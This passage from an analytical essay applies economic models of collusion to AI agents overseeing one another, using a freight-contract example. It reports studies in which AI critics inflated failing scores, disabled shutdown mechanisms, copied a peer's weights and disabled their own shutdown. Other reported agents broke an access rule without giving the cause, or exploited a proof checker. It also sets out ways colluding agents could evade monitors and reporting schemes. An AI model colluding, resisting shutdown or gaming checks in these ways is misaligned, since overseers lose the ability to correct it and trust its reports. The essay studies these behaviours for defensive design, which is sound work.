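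Agents may also pay a supervisor to stop monitoring them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying the supervisor to misreport. A guardian that never opens the depot scale's records makes no false statement that anyone could find. Fixed code should therefore log which checks the guardian ran.

### When nobody has to pay

The calculation changes if the guardian itself gains from the side agreement. Call that gain *g*. By speaking, the guardian gives up *g* as well as any bribe, so the condition becomes

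*r* ≥ *g* + *S* / (1 + *λ*).

Suppose each contract under the side agreement also adds 2 to the guardian's score. Then *g* is 20 over the life of the arrangement, and the reward has to rise from 20 to 40. Making secret payments impossible would lower the required reward only to 20, because *λ* has no effect on *g*. If the guardian shares the agents' goal and doesn't value the reward, no *r* is large enough. A company that has searched for bribes and found none has therefore ruled out only one kind of capture.

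Tirole's model suggests that a principal can partly remedy this by tying the supervisor's reward to an observable result linked to the true quality of the work. The carrier could score the guardian partly on later repair bills, which would give the guardian a reason to care about overloaded trucks. But repair bills arrive late and have many other causes, so the incentive would be weak.

### How often people have to check

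Laffont and Tirole also work out how much outside checking keeps a supervisor honest. In their model, a regulator knows whether a firm's costs are low or high, and the firm profits if the regulator reports them as high. Consumers can pay to investigate, and a regulator that they catch lying loses its income *w* and the bribe. Lying stops paying once the chance of discovery reaches

*S* / (*S* + (1 + *λ*)*w*).

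With *S* at 40 and *λ* at 1, it takes a 25% chance of discovery to deter a guardian whose post is worth 60 to it, and a 50% chance if the post is worth only 20. Paying a supervisor well therefore reduces how closely it must be watched, provided that it values what it would lose.

Somebody must also have a reason to investigate. Under one of the model's two pricing rules, the price consumers pay doesn't depend on the regulator's report, so they never investigate and the regulator always lies when the firm's costs are low. The retailer similarly has little reason to check truck weights, since its goods arrive either way. The driver would make a better watchdog because the weights affect him.

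Several supervisors may be harder to bribe than one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and information among self-interested regulators can limit capture. Suppose one supervisor sees truck weights and another sees late deliveries. Neither knows what the whole arrangement is worth to the agents, so a supervisor that wants to be sure they will accept its offer has to ask for a small bribe. A smaller reward is then enough to keep it honest. The result depends on supervisors making such safe offers. Two supervisors with a common goal could instead pool what they know.

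### Models that protected other models

Some evidence now suggests that AI supervisors go easy on the models they supervise even when offered nothing in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, placed models in a fictional AI company. Each model acted as a critic that either reviewed another model's work or managed the server holding that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. Nobody asked the critic to prevent this, and it learned only about its past dealings with the other model.

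*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the tasks in more detail. In one, the researchers chose 20 of the other model's answers that should fail, and the critic marked them against a benchmark. The shared history came with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All seven models in the first version of the study protected their peers in some way, as did an eighth added later. They raised failing scores above the threshold, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused such tasks, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

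Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. *Who Is Your Evaluator Protecting?* (2026), a blog post on the study, points out that these are peak rates for particular pairings of model and behaviour. Neither rate measures dishonest reviewing, the behaviour closest to a guardian's job.

It is also unclear why the models did this. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind researchers had reported that models tried to save themselves in such tests largely because prompts stressed the assigned goal, and that the behaviour almost vanished without those prompts. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team still lists role-playing as a possible explanation, and a scenario with a fictional company and a doomed colleague does invite it. Berkeley RDI's newsletter,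 *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), describes "peer-preservation" as a label for behaviour that implies nothing about intent.

The replication covered five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to more trusted peers, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different figures when it ran that model again. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across four models, protection of people did not differ significantly from protection of AI systems.

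This counts against the idea that the critics were siding with their own kind. But a good working relationship still made the critics more lenient, which is less reassuring for the freight companies, because the guardian deals with the two agents every day and may never hear from the driver.

### Influence that the agent did not report

A guardian may also follow the example of the agents around it. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test that his employer Check Point, a security vendor that sells controls for AI agents, published in October 2026. An agent had to complete a financial report that required a file from a forbidden folder. To obey its instructions, it had to report that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board of messages that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates.

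The agent broke the rule less often when teammates openly tried to persuade it to. It did so in 33% of runs without persuasion, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that a violation would do less harm than the delay, and 17% when one asked it to return a favour. But the agent was much more likely to break the rule after teammates who had promised to obey announced that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. In the main experiment, which had a separate baseline, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate went back on the promise, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

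In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation for about 90% of them. In the rest, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted.

The test used a single unnamed model, and the researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent started out undecided, which left it open to influence. The agent was also an ordinary worker, not a mediator. Eight colleagues changing their minds might be fair evidence that a rule has changed. Laurmaa similarly suggests that a reversal may look like new information, in which case the teammates manipulated the agent but did not capture it.

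Either way, an auditor who relied on the agent's explanations would have missed the cause. The companies should keep an ordered record of everything a guardian reads before each decision. They should also worry more about a steady run of contracts in which leniency looks normal than about agents that openly ask for leniency.

### What each defence leaves open

No single defence closes every route to capture.

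| Defence | Main route it narrows | A route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator from a different model family | Shared origin | Side payments |
| Several mediators with separate information | Side payments | Shared interests |
| Direct contact with the people represented | Control of information | Shared interests |
| Audits against those people's stated wishes | Slow adoption of the agents' outlook | Control of information |
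| Short terms of office | Slow adoption of the agents' outlook | Shared origin |
| A right to dismiss the mediator | Side payments | Shared interests |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, would let the governing contract require an overseer to run on a different model. This reduces collusion between copies and the tendency of models to favour their own output. But the models in the Berkeley study came from several developers and all of them protected peers, so using another developer's model does not guarantee an impartial overseer. The blog post *Who Is Your Evaluator Protecting?* argues that hiding three things from the evaluator may help more: that it is judging an agent, what will follow from its verdict, and any history it has with that agent. The freight guardian could receive only the contract terms and the scale reading, and fixed code could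 act on its answer. The post infers this approach from the Berkeley study, and nobody has shown that it works in practice.

When there are several mediators, each should reach its verdict before seeing the others'. Hiding the verdicts takes almost no effort. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, a forum post, summarises research from Waterloo in which models worked out a correct answer but submitted a wrong one because the prompt claimed that other models had agreed on it. AlphaSignal's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* reports that GPT-5.4's result on one benchmark fell from 0.98 to 0.10 when it faced a single auditor. AlphaSignal also found contradictions between the research paper's figures and its text, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

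Direct contact with the driver gives the guardian facts that the agents haven't filtered. After some trips, the guardian could ask him whether the truck felt heavy and whether he got his rest breaks. He can describe what happened on the road even though he may not know what the contract permits. A guardian that shares the agents' interests could ignore his answers, so the answers should also go to the union representative or safety officer who speaks for him.

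An audit can compare the guardian's decisions with the list of protected interests that people approved. If the guardian is an AI, the auditor can also run its original saved version on the same cases, which would be impossible with a human official. If the current guardian approved 50 contracts this month and the original would have refused 6 of them, someone should read those 6, because the guardian's standards may have drifted. The comparison can't reveal a bias the original already had, and both versions will make the same mistake if the agents supplied false facts.

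Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions to form, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. For an AI guardian, a new term could mean starting again without any memory of these two agents. But short terms also reduce what the guardian would lose if dismissed. If they cut the value of its post from 60 to 20, the required chance of discovery doubles from 25% to 50%, unless secret payment also becomes harder. Laffont and Tirole expect this, because frequent rotation makes trust harder to build. To bring the figure back to 25%, *λ* would have to rise from 1 to 5. A new guardian also knows less, and may rely on the agents to explain how things work.

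The right to dismiss a mediator helps only if the right parties hold it. If the two companies can replace a guardian whenever it blocks too many contracts, they can give its developer a reason to supply one that blocks fewer. The driver's representative should therefore have a say in any dismissal and be able to request one. Idowu and colleagues also warn that a developer can relaunch a sanctioned agent with slight changes, so a dismissal should cover the underlying model and its close variants.

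The guardian must have no control over its own removal. In the Berkeley study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

The companies can also limit what a captured guardian can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* lets the overseer refuse an action, narrow it or send it to a person, but only people can approve it. It also limits refusals, because a wrongful one could put a company in breach of contract. Without those limits, a captured guardian might block one carrier's offers to favour another.

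### Habit, bribes and shared goals

Agents can evade the guardian without intending to, mostly because the guardian slowly adopts their outlook. Fresh terms and comparison with the saved version should work well against this, since nobody is trying to defeat them. But a fresh guardian facing the same incentives may drift again, as the replacement agents did in Cahyono's code-checking experiment.

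When agents evade out of self-interest, the three-level model applies almost directly. The agents can buy the guardian's silence, but the companies can outbid them if the guardian values the reward. More capable agents may find cheaper ways to pay in secret, and the companies can't observe *λ*. The companies should therefore assume that *λ* is zero and offer the full 40, which is still far less than the 100 that people stand to lose.

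United evasion defeats a guardian that shares the agents' goal. Such a guardian will turn down the reward, and a fresh copy will do the same. A guardian from another model family works only if its goals differ from the agents', which is hard to verify. The weight limit still holds if fixed code enforces it using the depot scale's readings, and the driver can still call his representative. Against agents like these, a guardian's refusal may be worth investigating, but the companies should not treat the lack of one as evidence that a contract is safe.

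## Rewards for agents that report collusion

A guardian may miss the freight agents' side agreement or keep quiet about it, but the two agents know what they have agreed to overlook. A reporting reward is meant to get that information from an agent that values the reward more than its partner's cooperation.

### Participants, witnesses and informants

Competition authorities have long fought cartels with leniency programmes, in which the first member to confess escapes punishment. Idowu and colleagues give the example of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices. MAN had revealed the cartel, so it avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

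A bounty goes to a witness who took no part in the collusion. In the freight example, the witness could be a third agent that books the warehouse's loading bays and notices that nobody ever claims for late trucks. Some American regulators pay informants a share of the fines they collect, and research that Idowu and colleagues cite suggests the practice brings in many more good tips.

The companies could also deploy an informant agent, an AI system that looks for collusion and reports it. It might only watch, or it might disturb the market to see whether the other agents stay coordinated. Because its score depends on finding collusion, it may mistake ordinary business for collusion or even provoke collusion itself. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which an agent ordered to spy reported other agents' coordination, but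 had itself started the contact it observed.

An agent that reports collusion it took part in gives up its share of the side agreement, so its reward must be worth more than that share. A witness gives up only some time and the goodwill of the agents it reports, so a small bounty may be enough.

Among people, paying for reports seems to work better than only forgiving those who confess. In a laboratory experiment, the economist Maria Bigoni and her co-authors found that leniency deterred some cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, while rewards for members who reported brought prices down to the competitive level. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied human whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that programmes work better if they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously.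 All 30 cases involved people who spoke up, so they provide less evidence about what would have persuaded those who stayed silent.

### What a reward is for an AI agent

The directors of a truck company want to keep €1.2 billion, but an AI agent may have no use for money, so the companies have to decide what to offer an agent for reporting collusion. The reward could be a training signal, points in the agent's current task, or a promise.

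A training signal changes how later versions of the model behave. The agent that reports today gains nothing from that signal and doesn't have to believe anyone's promise of a reward. But a developer that rewards other things may train the model to stop reporting. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, with one shared reward for the group's result. They then ran versions saved at different stages of training through three scenarios, 30 times each.

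The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves, but they reported less in later versions. In a scenario where they could take control from a human committee, every run of the earliest version included a report to an independent inspector, but at most 7% of runs did in any later version. In a scenario modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the share of runs with a report to the evaluation team fell from 77% to zero. In the third scenario, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. The share who told the regulator fell from 68% to under 40%, then recovered to 53% by the end.

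For most of training, the agents in the attack scenario still considered alerting someone in nearly every run, so they had not simply stopped noticing the problem. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not isolate the cause. If they are right, developers who train agents as a team may need to reward reporting just to keep it at its initial level.

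Points are easier to offer, since a company can tell an agent that a confirmed report will add 25 to its score. Some models may ignore the points, just as two of the three models in Cahyono's code-checking experiment mostly ignored penalties.

A promised reward, such as a donation to a cause the agent favours or continued use of the model, comes later, so the agent has to believe the promise. Developers often test models with invented scenarios, which gives an agent reason to suspect that any generous offer is a test. If the freight agents' arrangement is worth 20 to each of them, a promise of 25 is not enough for an agent that thinks the chance of receiving it is below 80%. A company can make its promises more credible by keeping them and letting later agents see the record.

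### The price of a confession

Suppose that the reward, whatever its form, counts in the same unit as the freight agents' scores. With a 0.9 chance of another contract, continuing the side agreement is worth 20 to each agent, as before. If *T* is the harm that a reporter expects from retaliation, the reward *R* has to satisfy

*R* > 20 + *T*.

If the reporter could lose 4 because the partner made later contracts harder, a reward of 25 would still be just enough. The principals would otherwise lose 100, so paying the reward leaves them 75 better off.

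The reward has to grow as the relationship becomes more secure, but the principals can still afford it because they always stand to lose five times what one agent gains. When the chance of another contract is 0.99, for example, continuing is worth 200 to each agent, and the principals stand to lose 1,000.

Leniency can lower the price by making the partners afraid of each other. Suppose that an agent whose partner confesses first pays a fine of 25 and gets nothing more from the arrangement. Let *x* be the chance, at each contract, that the partner confesses. The value *V* of staying silent is then

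*V* = (1 − *x*)(2 + 0.9*V*) − 25*x*.

With no risk of betrayal, *V* is 20. A 2% risk at each contract reduces it to about 12.4, and a 5% risk to about 4.5. Above 7.4%, *V* is negative and the agent would confess in return for immunity alone. Idowu and colleagues recommend giving larger benefits to earlier reports, which strengthens this race to confess. But the race only begins if each agent has some doubt about the other, because *V* stays at 20 when they trust each other completely.

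### Lies and hunches

A reward of 25 also gives agents a reason to invent collusion. Suppose the companies audit every report, and the audits wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. A lie then earns 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 on average. If the companies fine an agent *F* for a report that the audit rejects, lying stops paying when

0.95*F* > 1.25,

or when *F* is above about 1.3. A fine of 1.4 is enough, which seems remarkably cheap.

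The same small fine, however, does little to deter guessing. A witness that risks only the fine gains by reporting whenever the chance of confirmation is above *F* / (*R* + *F*), which is 5.3% for a fine of 1.4. The manager could soon have many reports that are nearly all wrong, and would probably review them as carelessly as tired users review permission prompts. If she wants reports only from witnesses that are at least one-third sure, the fine has to be 12.5.

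A higher fine also discourages honest agents, because audits sometimes miss real collusion. Suppose audits confirm 80% of true reports, and that reporting ends the side agreement whether or not the audit confirms it. With a reward of 25 and a fine of 1.4, confessing is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 19.72, slightly less than the 20 from staying silent. If the agent also expects retaliation worth 4, the reward has to be a little over 30. Raising the fine to 12.5 as well increases the required reward to about 33.

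How well these rewards work depends on the quality of the audits. Idowu and colleagues point out that a human whistleblower can hand over emails and documents, whereas an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability that nobody can check. Auditors can use records from the depot scale and the warehouse gate to confirm a report about heavy loads or late trucks without relying on any agent's account.

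### Staged collusion

Two agents can also collude to collect the reward. They agree to ignore one heavy load, and the retailer's agent reports the carrier's agent. The next month they swap roles. If the reward is 25 and the fine on the reported partner is 10, the pair gains 15 each time. The audit doesn't prevent this, because the reported collusion did happen.

Staging stops being profitable only if the fine on the reported partner is at least as large as the reward plus any points the pair keeps from the collusive contract. The pair earned 4 points from that contract, so the fine should be at least 29 unless the companies take those points back.

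This rule limits how large a reward a company can offer. A reward of 25 requires a partner that can lose 25, and a developer can relaunch a penalised agent under a new name. The fine should therefore come out of a deposit that the agent's operator paid in advance.

### A contract with deposits

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed such a scheme for embodied agents, which control robots or vehicles. It works in five steps:

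1. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins the system.
2. A colluder that wants to report sends the system's manager an anonymous notice. Its signature proves that one of the registered agents sent it, but not which one.
3. The colluder pays a second deposit and describes the plan before the group carries it out.
4. The manager watches whether the accused agents do what the report predicted.
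5. If they do, a program on a blockchain pays the reporter the other colluders' honesty deposits. If they don't, the reporter loses its second deposit. Only the first valid report earns anything.

If *n* agents collude and each has posted an honesty deposit of *D*, the one that reports gains (*n* − 1)*D*. Its partners lose the same amount, so a group can't make money by staging collusion. For the two freight agents, a deposit of 25 from each would finance a reward of 25.

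Liu and colleagues tested the scheme with language models in a simulated pool of tasks, each worth 100. With no honesty deposit, the models always colluded. With no randomness in their output, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. With much more randomness, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for every model.

The researchers also tested the scheme with parts removed. Without the reward, DeepSeek at first colluded less as the deposit rose, but its collusion rate was back up to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. Without anonymity, its collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 was 85% instead of 63%. The results suggest that some models respond to a reward in their task, although a prompt that spells out everyone's payoffs makes the right answer unusually easy to find.

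The contract gives no reward for a report that arrives after the damage has begun, so that an agent can't profit from collusion and then collect a reward for reporting it. This rule works well for a single plot, such as two robots blocking a third, but poorly for the freight agents, whose arrangement does harm from its first contract. Neither of them would ever have a reason to confess. The companies could accept late reports and deduct the 2 points that the agent gained from each earlier contract.

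### Protecting the agent that reports

Colluders can counter the reward with deposits of their own. Suppose each freight agent gives a third party a bond worth 30, which it forfeits if it reports. An agent that confesses then loses 50 instead of 20, so a reward of 25 is too small. If the companies raise the reward, the agents can raise the bond. Liu and colleagues require the reward to be larger than any such bond, but the colluders can choose the bond after they see the reward. The reporter's real protection is that its partners can't tell whose bond to seize.

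Liu and colleagues put the chance of identifying the reporter at one in ten, because ten agents were registered. But the colluders can rule out any agent that didn't know about the plan. If only the members of a group of five knew, each loyal member has four suspects. If there are two partners, the one that didn't report knows who did.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied this problem in human organisations. An investigator who acts on every report, and only on reports, reveals to the accused that somebody reported them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that investigators not act on every report and sometimes investigate when there has been no report.

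Suppose the carrier's agent thinks there is a 10% chance, in any month, that its partner has reported it. If the manager inspects trucks only after a report, an inspection proves betrayal. Now suppose that she inspects in 90% of the months when she has a report and in 30% of those when she hasn't. After an inspection, the chance that the partner reported is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

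An agent that retaliated after every inspection would punish a loyal partner three times out of four. Blurring can therefore protect a reporter who has only one partner, which the anonymous signature can't do. But it requires inspections in 36% of months instead of 10%, and the manager has to wait a while before acting on some true reports. She also has to pay the reward where the partner can't see it, and base any fine on evidence that an ordinary inspection could have found.

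### Rewarding betrayal without a report

Many pricing algorithms cannot report collusion, but they can break from a cartel by cutting their prices. Other sellers usually punish this by cutting theirs. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) in which the market's operator tops up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others punish it. In theory the operator never pays, because every seller rushes to cut first and prices fall at once.

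Sellers that trust each other could stage a price war and share the top-ups, much as the freight agents could stage collusion. A human cartel would struggle to enforce such a deal, since no court would uphold it. AI agents might find it easier if they can verify each other's commitments, or if they are copies that make similar decisions.

A revised version of Banerjee's paper, dated May 2026, protects the price-cutter with customers instead of payments. Suppose petrol stations have been charging 1.80 for fuel that costs them 1.00. Buyers with half of the total demand commit to purchase for five periods from a station that will sell to them at 1.56. If the other stations start a price war, the station that accepted would earn 0.20 per period without the commitment. With it, the station earns half of that, 0.10, in the open market and 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 from the committed buyers, for a total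 of 0.38.

In simulations with two learning algorithms, this scheme reduced prices from 11.75% above the competitive level to 6.23% above it, closing about 47% of the gap. When the sellers had different costs, it closed about 36%. The algorithms observed only the resulting profits, never the scheme itself, so the reward worked purely as a training signal and didn't require anyone to believe a promise or check an accusation.

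The freight companies could borrow the idea, since an agent can betray its partner by raising queries and claiming penalties again. They could use fixed code to guarantee such an agent a month of ordinary loads, which would leave its partner little room to punish it. But the scheme needs a form of betrayal that the companies can see and would welcome. If they rewarded every penalty claim, agents would file claims against trucks that were on time.

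### Agents that reported without a reward

On 3 September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a case study in which agents reported wrongdoing without being offered anything for doing so. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents had a public message board, direct messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. They were instructed not to cheat and warned that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

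In the first hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The library published every accepted proof automatically, so other agents came across the false ones and copied the method. Within half an hour, the agents had gotten false proofs accepted for all 34 remaining problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
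| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Warned others, complained or refused to take part |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working and never noticed |

One agent confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report. Others organised a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. They sent their complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

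Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 objected to it. That is much better than in the Hugging Face incident, where no agent is known to have reported to people. A bounty would have added little here, since the companies would first have needed someone to read the reports. It might have encouraged some of the other 62 agents to look for cheating, but an instruction might have done the same.

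The whistleblowers still had something to gain. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so the cheaters were taking points from everyone else, and reopening the problems would have helped the honest agents. The whistleblowers were also witnesses and victims of the cheating, so none of them had to give up a profitable arrangement to report it, as a freight agent would. The study is therefore encouraging about whether agents will report cheating they witness, but it gives little information about whether they would confess to their own.

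The converts quickly stopped believing the announced threat. One saw that others had cheated without consequences and reasoned that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". An agent that sees reports go unanswered could likewise stop believing in a promised reward. The Indian Express reports that the researchers recommend rules that agents help to set and sanctions that increase with repeated violations.

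Simply asking for reports can also make a large difference. Guey and colleagues had four models look up facts on a simulated message board where one AI had left a message for another, such as an instruction to cancel a booking and hide the change. In 16 of 128 sessions with a plain-text message, the models told their user that it was meant for another AI. When one sentence in the prompt asked them to mention messages addressed to other agents, they did so in 127 of 128.

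With encoded messages, the same instruction raised the number of cases reported from 0 to 70 of 128, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol reported every case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 4 of 32, largely because its provider's filter cut off most of those sessions. These models were bystanders too, but an instruction costs nothing and creates no incentive to lie, so the companies should try it before they pay for bounties.

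People may also be willing to report at their own expense. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), participants told a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls. False reports took money from a charity. Another 300 people could pay to flag an instruction. Flagging it cancelled the participant's gain in the charity's favour.

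The observers flagged more often when the request was more unethical, whether it went to a person or an AI. Participants made more unethical requests of AI agents, so observers flagged those requests more often, enough to offset all the additional harm from using AI. But the observers could read the instruction they were judging. The carrier's driver has similarly direct evidence when he feels that his truck is too heavy, but a manager looking at a courteous exchange between two agents does not.

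### Which agents a reward can move

A reward for confessing does little against unintended evasion, because an agent has to recognise collusion before it can report it. The carrier's agent may have gradually stopped querying heavy loads without making anything it would call an agreement. Idowu and colleagues also warn that an agent may have learned to collude without representing it as collusion. The companies can instead ask for observable facts, such as any month in which an agent left a penalty unclaimed. A witness can report these without judging anyone's intentions.

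The reward is designed to counter self-interested evasion. Companies can pay 25 or 30 to avoid a loss of 100, as long as the agent values the reward and believes it will be paid. The audit is the weak point, because more capable agents will fabricate better evidence. If audits wrongly confirmed half of all false reports, the fine needed to deter lying would rise from 1.3 to 25. Records that the agents can't alter therefore matter more as agents improve.

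United evasion takes two forms, and a reward affects them differently. Suppose the freight agents are exact copies, and each wants a high score for itself but expects the other to do whatever it does. If one reports the collusion, so does the other. Under a rule that pays the first reporter 25 and fines its partner 25, each copy has an even chance of being first, so reporting yields 0 on average, compared with 20 for staying silent. The rule that leads ordinary partners to report each other therefore gives copies a reason to stay silent.

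Paying both partners 25 each would change their minds, and the total of 50 would still be less than the 100 that people stand to lose. But a standing offer to pay both partners and fine neither would encourage agents to stage collusion for the reward. The companies could instead declare a single amnesty without warning, covering only existing arrangements.

Even that fails if the agents share a goal, and a lack of reports then doesn't show that nothing is wrong. An AI witness may not help either, since the models in the Berkeley study protected their peers without any payment. The companies would then need reports from someone who doesn't share the agents' goal, such as the driver, and someone to read those reports as they arrive.

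## Random pairing of agents

Random pairing is meant to make betraying a partner attractive without the payment that a reporting reward provides. The freight agents' side agreement depends on each expecting to deal with the other again, and choosing partners at random makes another encounter unlikely.

A company can randomise the counterparty, so the carrier's agent faces a different retailer's agent for each contract. It can also randomise the overseer, so the agents can't predict which guardian will check their terms. Or it can keep changing the names agents see, so they don't know whether they have met a partner before. Idowu and colleagues suggest all three for AI systems, along with a steady supply of new agents that have never learned to collude.

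Two companies can keep working together even if their agents are paired at random. For example, a retailer can keep using the same carrier while each company randomly picks one of its many agents to negotiate each contract, as long as those agents have separate memories and scores.

### The chance of meeting again

Let *δ* be the chance, after each contract, that an agent will have another contract to settle, whether with the same partner or a new one. Economists call this the discount factor because it determines how much the future counts. In the freight example, an agent that cheats a fixed partner gains an extra 1 now and loses 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*) later, so the side agreement holds if *δ* is at least 1/3, as before.

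Now suppose that a lottery picks each partner from *m* agents, and that only the victim of a cheat holds a grudge. The cheater meets its victim in one contract out of *m*, so the expected loss is *m* times smaller. The side agreement then holds only if

*δ* ≥ *m* / (*m* + 2).

With 100 possible partners, cooperation holds only if *δ* is at least 0.98. At the earlier value of *δ*, 0.9, cheating is the better choice whenever there are more than 18 possible partners.

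An agent has a discount factor of 0.98 if it expects to settle about 51 contracts in all, which takes about 15 minutes at 200 contracts an hour. If it expected 1,600 contracts, the pool would need almost 3,200 partners. The faster agents work, the sooner they meet again, and the less a lottery of any given size achieves. The companies could instead retire each agent, or erase its memory, after 40 contracts. Even on its first contract, such an agent would expect to lose only 0.78 by cheating one partner in a pool of 100.

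A partial lottery is much less effective. If half of an agent's contracts go to a standing partner, the two agents' side agreement holds whenever *δ* is at least 1/2.

Agents can also defeat the lottery by warning each other. If they keep a shared record of cheaters and no agent does favours for anyone on it, a cheater loses 2 at every later contract, whoever the partner is, and the threshold returns to 1/3. An official rating system could become such a record by accident, since counterparties may give bad ratings to an agent that claims every penalty. Idowu and colleagues propose trust scores as well as changing pseudonyms, but a score that agents can see would undo much of what the pseudonyms achieve. The companies should base any score on physical records, such as the depot scale's, and show it only to people.

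### How distrust can hold strangers together

Even without names or records, agents may be able to keep a side agreement going. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation when each member knows only what has happened to him personally. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains the "contagion strategy" behind this result. In the freight example, it would work like this:

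1. Every agent begins by doing favours for whoever it meets.
2. An agent that cheats, or meets a cheat, stops doing favours for anyone.
3. Its later partners see this and stop too, so the distrust spreads until it comes back to the original cheater.

Suppose there are 100 agents on each side of the market. At first, the number that have stopped doing favours roughly doubles each round. About 70% have stopped after seven more rounds, and 99% after nine. A cheater that keeps cheating earns 3 from every partner that still does favours and nothing from the rest. If both the cheater and its victims follow the strategy, cheating is worthwhile only when *δ* is below about 0.86.

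| Partner | Who punishes a cheat | Discount factor needed | Contracts the agent must expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | The victim | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Random, from 100 | The victim alone | 0.98 | 51 |
| Random, from 100 | Everyone the distrust reaches | About 0.86 | About 7 |
| Random, from 100 | Everyone, through a shared record | 0.33 | 1.5 |

The contagion strategy can fail because victims may not want to punish. An agent could keep doing favours after meeting its first cheat, because spreading distrust would spoil its later contracts. Kandori's solution requires an agent to lose so much by doing a favour for a cheat that a victim prefers to stop. Pei points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows, and that a single betrayal ends all cooperation.

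Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) solves both problems by adding an amnesty. After every round, the agents look at a public random number, perhaps the last digits of a fuel price, and for some values they all forgive and start again. Victims are then more willing to punish, since the distrust they spread will end anyway. In Pei's version of the proof, the chance that distrust continues for another round is the threshold divided by the actual discount factor. For freight agents with a *δ* of 0.9, that chance is about 95%, so the chance of amnesty each round is about 5%.

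Sufficiently patient agents don't need the public number. They can treat Monday's contracts and Tuesday's as separate games, so that a betrayal on a Monday disrupts cooperation only on Mondays. Ellison also found that cooperation can survive occasional mistakes.

These results prove that such cooperation is possible, but they don't show that anyone will find it. In the laboratory, people in fixed pairs developed a cooperative norm with experience, while people matched at random did not. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents would do better, but they might, because the strategy is in the textbooks they learned from and copies of a model could settle on it without discussion.

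Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, studied groups in which some players never cooperate. They found that when players are anonymous, cooperation becomes impossible in large groups, given a technical assumption about how the number of players who never cooperate varies. This limit could help principals. In the freight market, a player that "never cooperates" is an agent that queries every heavy load and claims every penalty, so the companies could add a few of these strict agents to the pool and keep their number secret.

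The theorem concerns very large groups, so it gives no guarantee for a pool of 100. If agents can recognise each other, the group has to be large compared with the square of the number of contracts an agent expects. An agent that expects 100 contracts would need to be in a group of far more than 10,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that communities can escape the problem by splitting into smaller groups. Agents might form such groups by stalling with strangers until they draw a familiar partner, so a failed negotiation should go to a person instead of back into the draw.

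### Rotating officials and auditors

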